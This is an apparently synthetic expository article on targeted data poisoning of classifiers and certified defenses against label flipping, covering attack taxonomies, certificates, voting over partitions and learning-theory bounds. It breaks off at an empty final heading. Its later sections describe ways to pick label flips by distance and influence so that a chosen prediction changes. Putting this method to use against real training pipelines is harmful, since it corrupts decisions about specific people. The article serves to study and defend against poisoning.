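# Instance-targeted data poisoning and certified robustness to label flipping by randomized smoothing

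## Training labels, label flips and attacks on a single prediction

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. In an instance-targeted attack, the attacker changes training data so that the finished model gets one chosen case wrong, such as a particular email or loan application. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to counter this threat by proving, for a given prediction, that an attacker could have tampered with up to a certain number of training examples without changing the outcome. Some of these proofs cover only changes to labels, the answers that accompany the training examples. In this approach, the defender deliberately flips labels at random and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions.

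A spam filter that learns from user reports illustrates the basic terms. The operator collects old messages, each with a user's verdict of spam or legitimate. A message together with its verdict is a training example. The verdict is its label, and the measurable properties of the message, such as the words in it, are its features. All the examples together form the training set. The learner is the whole procedure that takes a training set and returns a predictor, a function that assigns labels to new messages. A new message to be classified is a test example. "Learner" here covers the training procedure as well as the finished filter, because poisoning changes the training data. An attacker who instead leaves the filter alone and disguises the incoming message is carrying out a test-time attack, which is a different problem with its own literature.

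Outsiders can often add to a model's training data easily. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, in an organization that periodically retrains it on everyone's incoming mail. Anyone who can send mail to such an organization can contribute a small part of the training set. Where the labels come from a "report spam" button, anyone with an account can also set some of the labels.

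### What attackers want and what they can change

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter with a "dictionary" attack, which uses spam messages filled with ordinary English words. After retraining on these messages, the filter associates those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Adding about 100 such messages to a training set of 10,000 would have made the filter useless to most users.

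Other attackers want to change the prediction for one chosen test example, called the target instance. In the same study, a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid sends the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification in 60% of cases. The filter still works normally for all other mail, so the client has little reason to switch it off, as they soon would if it failed on everything, and may never learn that the bid existed.

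A third aim is to plant a backdoor. The filter works normally until a message contains a particular trigger, such as a meaningless string in the footer, and then lets that message through. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the test message, so Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, describe backdoors as poisoning combined with a test-time attack. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, used much the same division, with headings for availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning and a further one for model poisoning. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

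An attacker can pursue the same aim by different means. A label flip changes the label of one training example but not its features, as when somebody reports a genuine invoice as spam. An attacker may also add, remove or replace examples. Flipping is a special case of replacement, since one can swap a message for an identical copy with the opposite label. The contractor's attack only adds messages, and their labels are correct, because the messages that carry the rival's name really are spam. The labels also look right in a clean-label attack, where the attacker alters an example's features so slightly that a person checking it would still agree with its label. The attacker's budget is the largest number of training examples that he may change, by whatever means. A guarantee against ten label flips does not automatically hold against ten added messages.

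Many machine learning methods tolerate a fair number of wrong labels when the errors are random, but label flips chosen by an attacker can do much more damage. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared the two in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, using classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. On one artificial data set of 100 training points, a support vector machine with a flexible boundary misclassified 3.2% of test points. The error rose to 4.0% with 20 labels flipped at random, and to 32.4% with 20 flips selected by their algorithm. On many of ten real data sets, each cut down to 200 training examples, 20 chosen flips were enough to bring the same type of classifier to 50% error, which is no better than random guessing. These training sets are small, and the attack aimed to raise overall error rather than change a single prediction. Still,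 the comparison makes it hard to trust a defense tested only against random noise.

### Why an average guarantee leaves one person exposed

The earliest certificates against poisoning covered overall performance. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers a defender who removes outliers from the training set and then fits a classifier to the rest, while an attacker adds bad examples up to a set fraction of the original data. It gives an approximate upper bound on the test loss (the average penalty for errors on new data) that any such attack could cause. For images of handwritten ones and sevens (the MNIST-1-7 data set), the upper bound on error was 7%, even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data.

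That figure assumes an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, the attack with 30% poisoned data raised the error to 40%. The ceiling also depends on two assumptions, that training error and test error are close and that discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data. On IMDB film reviews, a text data set with many irrelevant features, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the outlier removal.

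Even if the guarantee held perfectly, it might not protect any particular applicant. Suppose a lender has proof that its model will decide correctly on at least 95% of applicants, whichever 50 training labels an attacker flips. That still allows 500 wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants, and the proof does not rule out an attacker choosing flips that cause a wrong decision for the applicant they are targeting.

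The guarantee does not limit each applicant's risk to 5%, because the 500 people hurt can differ from one attack to the next. One choice of 50 flips might hurt the first applicant on the list, another the second, and so on down to the last. All 10,000 could therefore be individually open to attack while the 95% guarantee remained true, because it limits how many people a single poisoned training set can hurt, not how many could be hurt if the attacker chose a different set for each person. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly set targeted attacks aside to study attacks that degrade the model as a whole, so their guarantee was not meant to cover this case.

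A pointwise certificate proves that the prediction for one test example would stay the same after any attack within a stated budget. For label-flipping attacks, the certified radius of that prediction is the largest number of flips the proof covers. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, recommend such certificates for decisions about who receives a loan or parole, where a guarantee for most of the population does not identify the people it leaves unprotected.

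The defender usually has only the training set it received, which may already have been attacked. A certificate against label flips still applies in this case. If the attacker flipped at most r labels, the clean labels differ from the received ones in at most r places, so a certificate of radius r computed on the received labels also covers the clean ones, and the prediction is the same as the clean data would have produced.

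The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that if the output is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways." A filter that marks every message as legitimate, whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius on every message but is useless. Researchers therefore tend to report certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This is an average over test examples, but it is computed from a separate guarantee for each one. The operator knows the certified radius of each prediction, but he can check whether the prediction is correct only if he has the true label.

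### Closing in on the number of flips from both sides

For any learner, training set and target instance, m denotes the smallest number of label flips that changes the prediction, if any number does. It is easy to find for a very simple learner, such as a spam filter that takes the majority label of the nine training messages most similar to the new one. If seven of the nine are labeled spam and two legitimate, any two flips still leave a majority for spam, but three flips from spam to legitimate among these nine produce a five-to-four majority for legitimate. Flips elsewhere in the training set have no effect, because similarity depends only on the features. So m is 3, and the prediction has a certified radius of 2. A certificate is exact when, as here, its radius is the largest number of flips that cannot change the prediction.

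The effect of label flips is harder to predict for most other learners, because each flip may shift the whole fitted model and its effect depends on which other labels are flipped. Trying every combination is impractical even for modest datasets. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

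In practice, therefore, people bound m from above and below. A proof that r flips are harmless gives a lower bound of r + 1, and an attack that succeeds with s flips gives an upper bound of s. If a certificate covers 12 flips and the best known attack needs 40, then m is between 13 and 40, inclusive. The bounds determine m exactly only when s equals r + 1. A wide gap may come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and we can't tell which from the two bounds alone.

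An attack that fails within 40 label flips does not rule out a better one that succeeds with 15. Likewise, a prover that cannot certify a prediction against 13 flips has not shown that any 13 flips would change it. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) states this limitation of its own tool, Antidote. The tool tracks intervals of possible values through the training of a decision tree, a classifier made of successive yes-or-no tests, and so covers every training set that results from removing up to a given number of examples. When it returns "robust", the answer is correct, but the intervals are wider than the true ranges, so it fails to certify some predictions that are robust. This approximation lets Antidote cover far more training sets than could be checked individually. For one image of a seven, it proved in 90 seconds that up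 to 192 malicious training examples could not have changed the prediction. Checking that claim by retraining would take about 10⁴³² separate training runs.

The two bounds apply to the same m only if they concern the same learner, and published comparisons do not always meet this condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot the certified accuracy of their smoothed classifier beside the results of attacks on an ordinary classifier with no defense or certificate. That comparison gives a sense of the defense's value, but the attacks give upper bounds only on the robustness of the undefended classifier. Those bounds are rather loose, since the researchers call the attacks rudimentary. They also attacked their own defense and found that the resulting upper bound tracked the certified lower bound reasonably well.

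(In work on overall loss the words change places. Steinhardt and colleagues measure damage where the pointwise literature measures robustness, so in their paper the certificate is the upper bound and the attack supplies the lower one.)

### From attack taxonomies to certificates

Theorists were studying learning from maliciously corrupted examples by 1985, but the security literature took shape with *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), in which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues distinguished attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe a finished model, and attacks on one or a few points from indiscriminate ones. They also speculated that some randomness in the placement of the decision boundary might make targeted attacks harder, because an attacker with imperfect feedback would have to do more work. The later certificates use randomness without relying on the attacker's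 ignorance. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov addressed label flips specifically, showing that an adversary with control over some training data could subvert a support vector machine. Xiao and colleagues followed in 2012 with a method for choosing flips under a budget. Certificates for overall loss arrived in 2017, and in 2020 Rosenfeld and colleagues presented what they call the first pointwise certified defense against any type of data poisoning. "First" is defensible for a purpose-built defense and for label flips, but not for pointwise proofs against poisoning in general, because Drews and colleagues had released their proofs for individual decision-tree predictions about two months earlier, in December 2019. Their system, Antidote, checks the predictions of an existing kind of learner against examples that an attacker may have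 added, while Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a new learner whose predictions come with certificates against label flips.

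## Defining the attack and the budget a learner can survive

Rosenfeld and colleagues built a certified defense and measured its performance on particular data sets. They left open the more basic question of how large a budget any learner can survive while still getting most test examples right, when the attacker knows which example comes next. Gao and colleagues studied this question in 2021. They first had to define the attack, the damage and the certificate precisely, and later theorists have mostly kept to their set-up.

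In what follows, S is the clean training set, n is the number of examples in it, and b is the attacker's budget. The target instance has features x and true label y. (Gao and colleagues write m for the size of the training set. Here m keeps its earlier meaning, the smallest number of label flips that changes a prediction.)

### What the attacker may do and what counts as damage

A replacing attacker swaps up to b training examples for any others. A flipping attacker changes up to b labels. An adding attacker inserts up to b examples, a removing attacker deletes up to b, and an adding-or-removing attacker may do both, up to b times each. All five may also reorder the training set, which can affect a learner that divides its data by position.

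A label flip is one kind of replacement, so a learner that provably survives b replacements also survives b flips, and an attack that succeeds with b flips shows that the learner can't survive b replacements. Gao and colleagues prove their guarantees against replacement and show the limits with attacks that only flip labels, so both the guarantees and the limits apply to label flipping.

The damage on a single example is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the prediction differs from the true label and 0 if it matches. (The paper prints this as 1[h(x) = y], which would charge the learner for its correct answers. The equals sign should be "not equal", and the rest of the paper treats it that way.) The targeted poisoning loss is the worst value the attacker can reach:

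loss_b(S, r, (x, y)) = the maximum of ℓ(L_r(S′), (x, y)) over every training set S′ that the attacker can make from S with budget b.

Here L is the learner, r stands for its random choices, and L_r(S′) is the predictor it returns after training on S′. The targeted poisoning risk is the average of this loss over test examples drawn from the population. The maximum comes before the average, so the attacker may poison the data differently for each test example. A guarantee about overall accuracy, such as the lender's 95%, therefore does not limit this risk.

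Robustness on a test example is the smallest budget b with which an attacker can make the prediction wrong. It is 0 if the prediction is already wrong and infinite if no attack works. Under label flips, it equals m for a correct prediction but not for a wrong one, because m is the number of flips needed to change the current prediction, whether or not it is correct.

The risk at budget b is the share of test examples with robustness b or less. The average robustness is the sum of the learner's accuracies under attack, each of which is one minus the risk, at budgets 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a filter's accuracy is 90% with no attack, 60% against one change, 20% against two and zero against three, an attacker needs 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7 changes on average. The area under a curve of accuracy against budget, which papers in this field often plot, is therefore the average robustness.

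### Why a finished model has no robustness of its own

These definitions treat risk and robustness as properties of the learner, because the learner retrains after an attack and may return a different predictor. Suppose two lenders both approve every applicant who earns more than $40,000. The first set that threshold by policy, while the second fitted it to last year's repayment records. Inspecting the two rules would reveal no difference, but flipping labels in the records would not affect the first lender's threshold and may move the second's by thousands of dollars.

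An auditor checking a certificate therefore needs the whole training procedure. If the operator used the training labels to choose the model's settings, that choice is part of the learner, and a certificate that treats the settings as fixed does not cover it.

For each test example, a certifying learner returns a label and a number that bounds the budget an attacker would need to change that label. Gao and colleagues require this bound to hold even when the label is wrong. They considered requiring it only for correct labels, but a learner usually can't know which labels are correct, and existing methods already meet the stricter requirement. Whether the label is correct matters only for certified correctness at b, the probability that a random test example gets both the right label and a certificate of at least b. Certified accuracy is the fraction of a finite test set that meets the same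 two conditions.

Some certificates hold for every possible training set, and Gao and colleagues call a learner that issues them universal. Others hold only with high probability, when the training set is a fair sample from the population. The distinction matters when the data may already be poisoned, because a training set that an attacker has edited is not a fair sample. Extending a certified radius from the received labels back to the clean ones therefore requires a universal certificate.

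### Four votes to one

Suppose a nearest-neighbor spam filter classifies each new message by majority vote among the five most similar training messages, and for one message, four of the five are labeled spam. Flipping one of those four labels still leaves a three-to-two majority for spam, but flipping two changes the prediction to legitimate. The smallest successful budget is therefore 2, and the certified radius, the largest number of flips that cannot change the prediction, is 1.

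Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the robustness of a correct nearest-neighbor prediction is half the winning label's lead over the runner-up, rounded up. Here the lead is 3, so the robustness is 2. The rule holds for replacement as well as for flips, since one replacement can swap at most one of the five neighbors.

Other attackers may need a different number of changes to flip the same prediction. An attacker who adds messages can place legitimate ones right beside the target, and each one pushes out the most distant of the five neighbors. He needs two additions if the two most distant neighbors are both labeled spam, but three if one of them is the only legitimate neighbor, because one addition then only replaces a legitimate vote with another. For an attacker who can only delete messages, the number depends on the labels of the next nearest messages. If the sixth and seventh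 are legitimate, two deletions are enough, but if the next fifty are all spam, he must delete more than fifty. Gao and colleagues computed these numbers for images of handwritten digits and found that deletion was by far the weakest attack.

Papers differ on whether they would report 2 or 1 in the spam example, which causes confusion. Gao and colleagues use both conventions. They first explain a certificate of b as meaning that the prediction survives an attack with budget b, which would make it 1 here. But their formal condition requires only that a successful attack need at least b changes, which allows a certificate of 2. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define the best possible certificate as the largest number of replacements that cannot change the prediction, divided by n, so they would report 1/n. A reader can compare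 two papers by checking what each would report for a prediction that a single flip overturns. A paper that counts harmless changes would report 0, and one that counts the changes an attacker needs would report 1.

Ties can also shift the count by one. If ten neighbors are split six to four, one flip produces a five-to-five tie. The rule of Gao and colleagues counts this as a success for the attacker, but whether the prediction changes depends on how the learner breaks ties. A precise certificate therefore includes the tie-breaking rule.

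### Attackers who know the seed

Many learners make random choices during training, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the order in which it reads the examples. A seed r fixes all of these choices. The strong attacker knows the seed before editing the data and can look for changes that work for that exact run. The weak attacker must commit to the changes before the learner trains with a fresh seed. In the formula for the loss, the strong attacker maximizes the loss for a given r, while the weak attacker maximizes the average loss over all r. The two are the same for a learner without random choices. Later papers call these settings public and private randomness.

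Whether an attacker can realistically know the learner's random seed depends on when the seed is drawn and whether it is reused. Somebody who reports a message as spam on Monday can't know a seed that the operator draws on Tuesday. But programmers often fix the seed to make runs repeatable, and then anyone with the code knows it. Gao and colleagues assume by default the strong attacker, who knows the seed.

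Their theorems concern PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when examples are enough for learning. A class of classifiers is PAC learnable if some learner, for any positive ε and δ and any data distribution, finds a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when given enough examples. Most of the theorems assume the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data. Gao and colleagues ask whether a learnable class stays learnable once an attacker can edit the training set.

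A learner can survive the weak attacker if the number of changed examples, b, grows more slowly than the training set size, n. The learner draws k = √(n/b) training examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that they include at least one changed example is at most k × b/n, which equals √(b/n). With 10,000 examples and 4 changes, the learner trains on 50 examples, and the chance of drawing a changed one is at most 50 × 4/10,000, or 2%. In at least 98% of runs, then, the attack has no effect. As n grows, the subsample also grows, so the error falls, and the chance of drawing a changed example shrinks.

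This defense requires the operator to discard 9,950 of his 10,000 examples, and it gives him no certificate. The 2% is a probability over seeds, so a person who receives one prediction cannot tell whether it came from a clean draw. The sampling does not hinder a strong attacker, because he knows which 50 examples the learner will use and makes his four changes among those.

### Votes that the attacker cannot reach

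To withstand the strong attacker, Gao and colleagues keep the small training sets but use all of them. They split the data into √(b × n) blocks of √(n/b) examples each, train a separate model on each block, and combine the models' predictions by vote. In the same example, this gives 200 blocks of 50. Four changes can corrupt at most 4 of the 200 models, again 2%, but now this limit holds regardless of what the attacker knows. This is a version of partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi had proposed as a practical defense.

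The proof has to show that the right label usually has a large enough majority to withstand the lost votes. If 50 clean examples are enough to train a fairly good model, then most of the 200 models are fairly good. Their mistakes can't all fall on the same large group of test examples, because the average error would then be too high. So for most test examples, at least two thirds of the models (134 or more) vote for the right label, and losing four of those votes doesn't change the prediction. The argument again needs b to grow more slowly than n, so that the blocks keep growing while the share of spoiled blocks goes to zero.

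The vote also supplies a universal certificate. If 150 of the 200 models vote for spam, 49 spoiled votes still leave 101 against 99, while 50 could produce a tie. The certificate is the number of winning votes minus half the total, which is 50 here. The radius is 49 under the convention that counts only harmless changes. Theorists call this learner improper because the classifier it produces comes from outside the original class. For example, a majority vote of 200 straight-line classifiers generally has a bent boundary.

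Reordering complicates the scheme if blocks are assigned by position, because an attacker who moves the first example to the end of the list shifts every block boundary and so changes all 200 blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore assign each example to a block by hashing its content, which makes position irrelevant. But replacing an example removes it from one block and may add the substitute to another, so a single change can corrupt two blocks. Their proof counts only one. With 150 votes out of 200, 25 replacements could force a tie, so the safe radius is 24. This correction changes only the constants in the theorem, but anyone who uses the certificate formula with hashed blocks has to halve it. A defender concerned only with label flips can hash the features alone, so that a relabeled example stays in its block.

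### When the attacker controls a fixed share of the data

Assuming that the budget grows more slowly than the training set favors the learner. If b is √n, the attacker may change 100 examples out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million. But an attacker who runs 1% of the accounts that report spam controls about 1% of the labels, however large the data set becomes.

Gao and colleagues prove an impossibility result about half-spaces under such an attacker. Half-spaces are classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary and assign one label to each side. Their example needs only three dimensions. The data lie on two circles of the same size, one directly above the other, with the origin halfway between them. Points on the upper circle are labeled +1 and those on the lower circle −1, so a horizontal boundary through the origin separates them perfectly.

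The attacker wants to change the prediction for one point on the upper circle. He flips every label on a short arc around that point and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. If he may flip a share β of all labels, he chooses arcs that each hold β/3 of the data, so he almost certainly stays within budget. A boundary tilted to pass through the ends of the two arcs fits the whole poisoned data set without error, so the learner receives exactly the data it would have received if that boundary were the true one. A good half-space learner must therefore find something close to the tilted boundary, and it then gets the target wrong.

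Every point on the circles has such an arc around it, so nearly every test example is vulnerable. Given enough data, the targeted poisoning risk of any learner, even an improper one, that can learn half-spaces to arbitrary accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 1 for any fixed β, however small. The attacker can also shift the arc by a random amount, so that the target can't be recognized by its position in the exact middle. Untargeted attacks are far milder. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that an attacker with the same share of the data who doesn't aim at a particular example can only raise the error to an amount proportional to that share.

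The construction depends on a peculiar distribution, in which every point has a boundary that misclassifies it but agrees with the true boundary on almost all the data. Gao and colleagues also study half-spaces when the examples are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the attacker cannot cause most points to be misclassified if the learner picks the half-space with the fewest training errors. With b changes, the attacker can add at most b errors to the true half-space and remove at most b from a false one. The learner can therefore choose a false half-space only if it disagrees with the true one on at most about 2b of the n examples. To misclassify a point at an angle θ from the true boundary, a half-space must tilt by at least θ, and so disagree with the true one on at least a share θ/π of the sphere. Any point at an angle of more than about 2π × b/n from the true boundary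 is therefore safe.

In high dimensions this protects fewer points than one would expect, because most of a sphere's surface lies within roughly 1/√d of any equator. Most predictions therefore survive a budget of order n/√d. With b = cn/√d and c = 1/502, the theorem gives certified correctness of about 99% once the training set is large enough. In 100 dimensions that is a budget of 0.02% of the data. Gao and colleagues also show that when c = 20, flipping labels between the true boundary and one tilted well past the target defeats every proper learner, meaning one that always returns a half-space, on 99% of test examples. The budget shrinks with the dimension at the same rate in both results, but the constants used here differ by a factor of about 10,000. In 10,000 dimensions, the guarantee holds when the attacker controls 0.002% of the data and the attack succeeds when he controls 20%, but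 the theorems don't settle what happens in between.

The requirement that the training set be "large enough" is also demanding here. The usual bound on the number of examples needed for training error to estimate true error reliably is of order d/ε². With the illustration's value of ε, that is more than 10 trillion examples for 100 dimensions. The certificates hold only for training sets that represent the population well.

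### The best error rate under a fixed share

Hanneke and colleagues also allowed arbitrary distributions and let the attacker replace a fixed share η of the examples. In the realizable case, the smallest achievable error is proportional to d × η, where d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For half-spaces through the origin, it equals the number of features.

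Their learner also partitions the data and takes a vote, but its block size, about 1/(7η) examples, depends only on η. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, there are 700 blocks of about 14 examples, and the attacker's 100 changes can corrupt at most one vote in seven. The blocks can be consecutive because their attacker can't reorder the data. They need to be large enough to train good models, but small enough to leave enough models to outvote the corrupted ones.

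Half-spaces in three dimensions now survive a fixed share of flips with an error of order 3η. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which concerns learners whose error goes to zero on clean data. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues uses blocks that stay at 14 examples even if the training set grows to a billion, so its error never falls much below d × η, with or without an attack. It therefore lacks the fine accuracy that the attacker on the two circles exploits.

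A deterministic learner achieves this rate, and the matching lower bound holds even against a learner with a secret seed, so in the realizable case secrecy can improve the error by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues say that a wide gap remains between the constants in their upper and lower bounds. A linear classifier with 1,000 features reaches d × η = 1 when one training example in a thousand is bad, and beyond that point the guarantee is vacuous. For learners that must return a half-space, the best error bound Hanneke and colleagues could prove is of order d³ × η, which becomes vacuous at a much smaller fraction of bad examples.

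They also split the error under attack into two parts that an operator could study separately: the ordinary error on clean data, and the share of test examples whose prediction the attacker can change, whether or not that prediction was correct. The error under attack is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum, so a learner with 3% ordinary error and 5% changeable predictions has an error under attack between 5% and 8%.

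### Noisy labels and the use of randomness

When honest users disagree about what counts as spam, no classifier fits even the clean labels. In this case, called agnostic, a learner is compared with the best classifier in the class. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing it with the best classifier under attack would make no sense, because poisoning risk is defined for learners, not for individual classifiers. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order d × η. They also prove that the constant can't be less than 2 for deterministic learners.

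Predicting a coin toss shows why. The learner sees n tosses of a biased coin and has to predict one more, and the attacker knows how that one will land. The learner will predict heads if the coin nearly always lands heads and tails if it nearly always lands tails, so at some bias in between it gives each answer about half the time, depending on the tosses it sees. At that bias, the attacker can reverse the learner's answer on almost every sequence by changing a small multiple of √n tosses. The attacker can therefore make the learner wrong almost every time, while always guessing the more likely side would be wrong at most half the time.

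In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that choosing the classifier at random removes this obstacle. Their learner picks each classifier with probability proportional to exp(−t × its training error), rather than always taking the one with the fewest errors. For a class of M classifiers, it sets t = √(ln M/η). The coin has two classifiers, "always heads" and "always tails", so t is about 8.3 when η = 1%. If 60% of the tosses are heads, the learner predicts heads with probability 84%, and an attacker who changes 1% of the tosses can lower this to 82%. If the tosses split 50.5% to 49.5%, the same attack reverses a majority vote but lowers the random learner's probability of predicting heads only from 52% to 48%.

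Even without an attack, this caution raises the learner's error rate on the 60% coin to 43%, from the 40% it would get by always guessing heads.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this protection can survive a strong attacker, even though a learner whose seed is known is as predictable as a deterministic one. The learner can use its seed to draw a single number between 0 and 1, and predict heads whenever that number is below the probability it would have given to heads. An attacker who shifts the probability from 84% to 82% then changes the prediction only if the number falls between the two. The seed doesn't depend on which test example comes up, so in 98 cases out of 100 knowing it doesn't help him. This works for any learner that does well against weak attackers, so the naive subsampling scheme fails against the strong attacker only because of how it uses its seed.

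The excess error (the error under attack minus that of the best classifier) is of order √(d × η), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no learner can do better. If d × η is 1%, the excess is on the order of 10 percentage points, compared with 1 in the realizable case, so noise in the honest labels makes poisoning much more effective. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can repeatedly force an excess of this order as the training set grows.

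These bounds describe growth rates, and their explicit constants are too loose for practical use. The upper bound, 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), is informative only when it is below 1, which requires d × η to be under about four in a million. The lower bound, √(dη)/36, is less than a third of a percentage point when d × η is 1%.

### Certifying that the answer is right

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) certifies that a prediction is correct, whereas the certificates discussed so far guarantee that poisoning does not change it. The learner returns a label and a level η. The label is guaranteed to be the true one if the true labeling rule belongs to the class of classifiers under consideration and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data.

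The learner's reasoning works much like elimination. The true classifier makes no errors on the clean data, so on the received data it makes at most as many errors as the attacker made changes. Suppose that among 10,000 received messages, the best classifier that labels the new message spam makes 30 errors, while every classifier that labels it legitimate makes at least 250. If the attacker changed no more than 249 examples, the true classifier can't be one that labels the message legitimate, so the message is spam. The learner returns "spam" with a level of 249/10,000. To find the two error counts, it trains once with enough copies of the new message marked as spam to force the resulting classifier to label it spam, and once with the copies marked as legitimate.

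No classifier in the class makes fewer than 30 errors, so either somebody corrupted at least 30 examples or the true rule isn't in the class.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that no other learner of this kind can guarantee its predictions on more test examples. With a budget of η, their learner guarantees its prediction on a test example when the true classifier agrees there with every classifier that differs from it on at most 2η of the training examples. Suppose instead that one of those classifiers gives the test example a different label. The attacker can then take the training examples on which the two classifiers disagree and, again using only label flips, give half of them one classifier's labels and half the other's. The resulting data is equally far from what either classifier would have produced, so there is no way to tell which one is true.

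The share of confident predictions depends on the data. For half-spaces and evenly spread examples, it is at least 1 − π√d × (2η + ε), where d is the number of features, η is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. With nine features, 1% poisoned data and ε = 0.1%, the bound is just over 80%.

The first condition is the weak one, because an operator can count errors but can't confirm from the data that the chosen class contains a perfect classifier. With human labels, it usually doesn't. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to this case with a weaker guarantee: an attacker may cause a confident mistake, but only on an example that every low-error classifier in the class would also get wrong. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors can also be computationally hard, even for half-spaces. Their fast method for half-spaces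 assumes a well-behaved distribution and an attacker who corrupts examples chosen at random. A certificate of stability requires neither assumption, and for that reason it can't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

If all the attacker's examples carry correct labels, elimination works even against an unlimited budget. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), Blum, Hanneke and colleagues consider an attacker who may add any number of examples that the true classifier labels correctly, so the true classifier always fits the training data perfectly. Suppose the learner always returns some classifier from the class that also fits perfectly. If all the classifiers that fit the clean data agree on a test example, the attacker can't change its prediction, because added examples can only rule out some of those classifiers and never the true one. The attacker can change predictions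 only where those classifiers disagree, though not necessarily on all such examples. A nearest-neighbor filter lacks this protection near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. There, an attacker can surround a borderline spam message with correctly labeled legitimate messages that resemble it more closely than any spam in the training set.

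## Finding how few changes alter a chosen prediction

For a nearest-neighbor filter, an evaluator can find the smallest successful attack by counting votes. For most other learners, the evaluator has to search for it by flipping some training labels, retraining, and checking whether the prediction for the target instance has changed. Each success gives only an upper bound on m, the smallest number of flips that works, and a better search may lower that bound. Trying every combination would take far too long, so in practice evaluators rank the training examples by how much each seems to matter to the target and flip labels in that order.

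### Ranking labels by distance and by influence

Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten ones and sevens using two rankings of the training images. For each test image, they kept whichever attack needed fewer label flips. The first ranking orders the training images by their distance from the target in feature space, which is the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that represent the images in the classifier. The program flips the label of the nearest image, then the next nearest, until the prediction changes. This method takes little computation but is crude. Flipping a neighbor that already has the label the attacker wants works against the attack, and the paper's description does not mention skipping such neighbors.

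The second ranking uses influence, an estimate of how much a flip would raise the loss at the target. Let z = (x, y) be a training example with label 0 or 1, z⁻ = (x, 1 − y) the same example with its label flipped, and θ the fitted parameters. The influence of the flip is approximately

−∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z⁻, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. A gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss on one example changes with each parameter, so the bracket gives the change in this example's gradient when its label flips. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the whole training set constrains the parameters in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the change in gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is large in directions that the data constrain only weakly. Multiplying by the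 leftmost gradient converts that shift into a change in loss at the target. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so dividing the result by n gives the estimated effect of one flip.

The formula is simpler for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Suppose the model correctly classifies a target message as spam with probability a. Flipping a training message from spam to legitimate then has influence (1 − a) × x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x, and a flip in the other direction has the same influence with a minus sign. The influence therefore measures how similar the two messages' features are, which is why ranking by distance can approximate ranking by influence. The two rankings can still differ. With a single feature, a target value of 2, a = 0.9 and H = 0.1, a spam message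 with the same value as the target has influence 4, while one with the value 3 has influence 6.

The program should retrain after each flip because the loss rises faster as the prediction weakens, which an estimate made at the start misses. With the same numbers and 100 training examples, an influence of 6 means that one flip raises the loss by about 0.06. At that rate, raising the loss from 0.11 (at 90% probability) to 0.69 (at 50%) would take about ten flips. Four are enough if H stays the same, because each flip lowers the weighted sum behind the probability by 0.6, and that sum starts at 2.2.

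On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues froze all but the top layer of a pretrained image network. Their program repeatedly flipped the most influential label and recalculated the influences using only the top layer. After each flip, it checked which test images had changed class. For each image, it kept the successful attack with the fewest flips, even if that attack was designed for a different image. The resulting bounds apply only to a learner with frozen features.

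Finally, they tried each attack in reverse. The paper doesn't define this, but it presumably means making the same flips from last to first. Suppose an attack flips A, B, C and D in that order, and the prediction changes at D. If flipping D, C and B is enough, A was unnecessary and the bound falls from four to three. Reversal can help only if the ranking was imperfect or the flips affect one another.

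### Examples that matter only together

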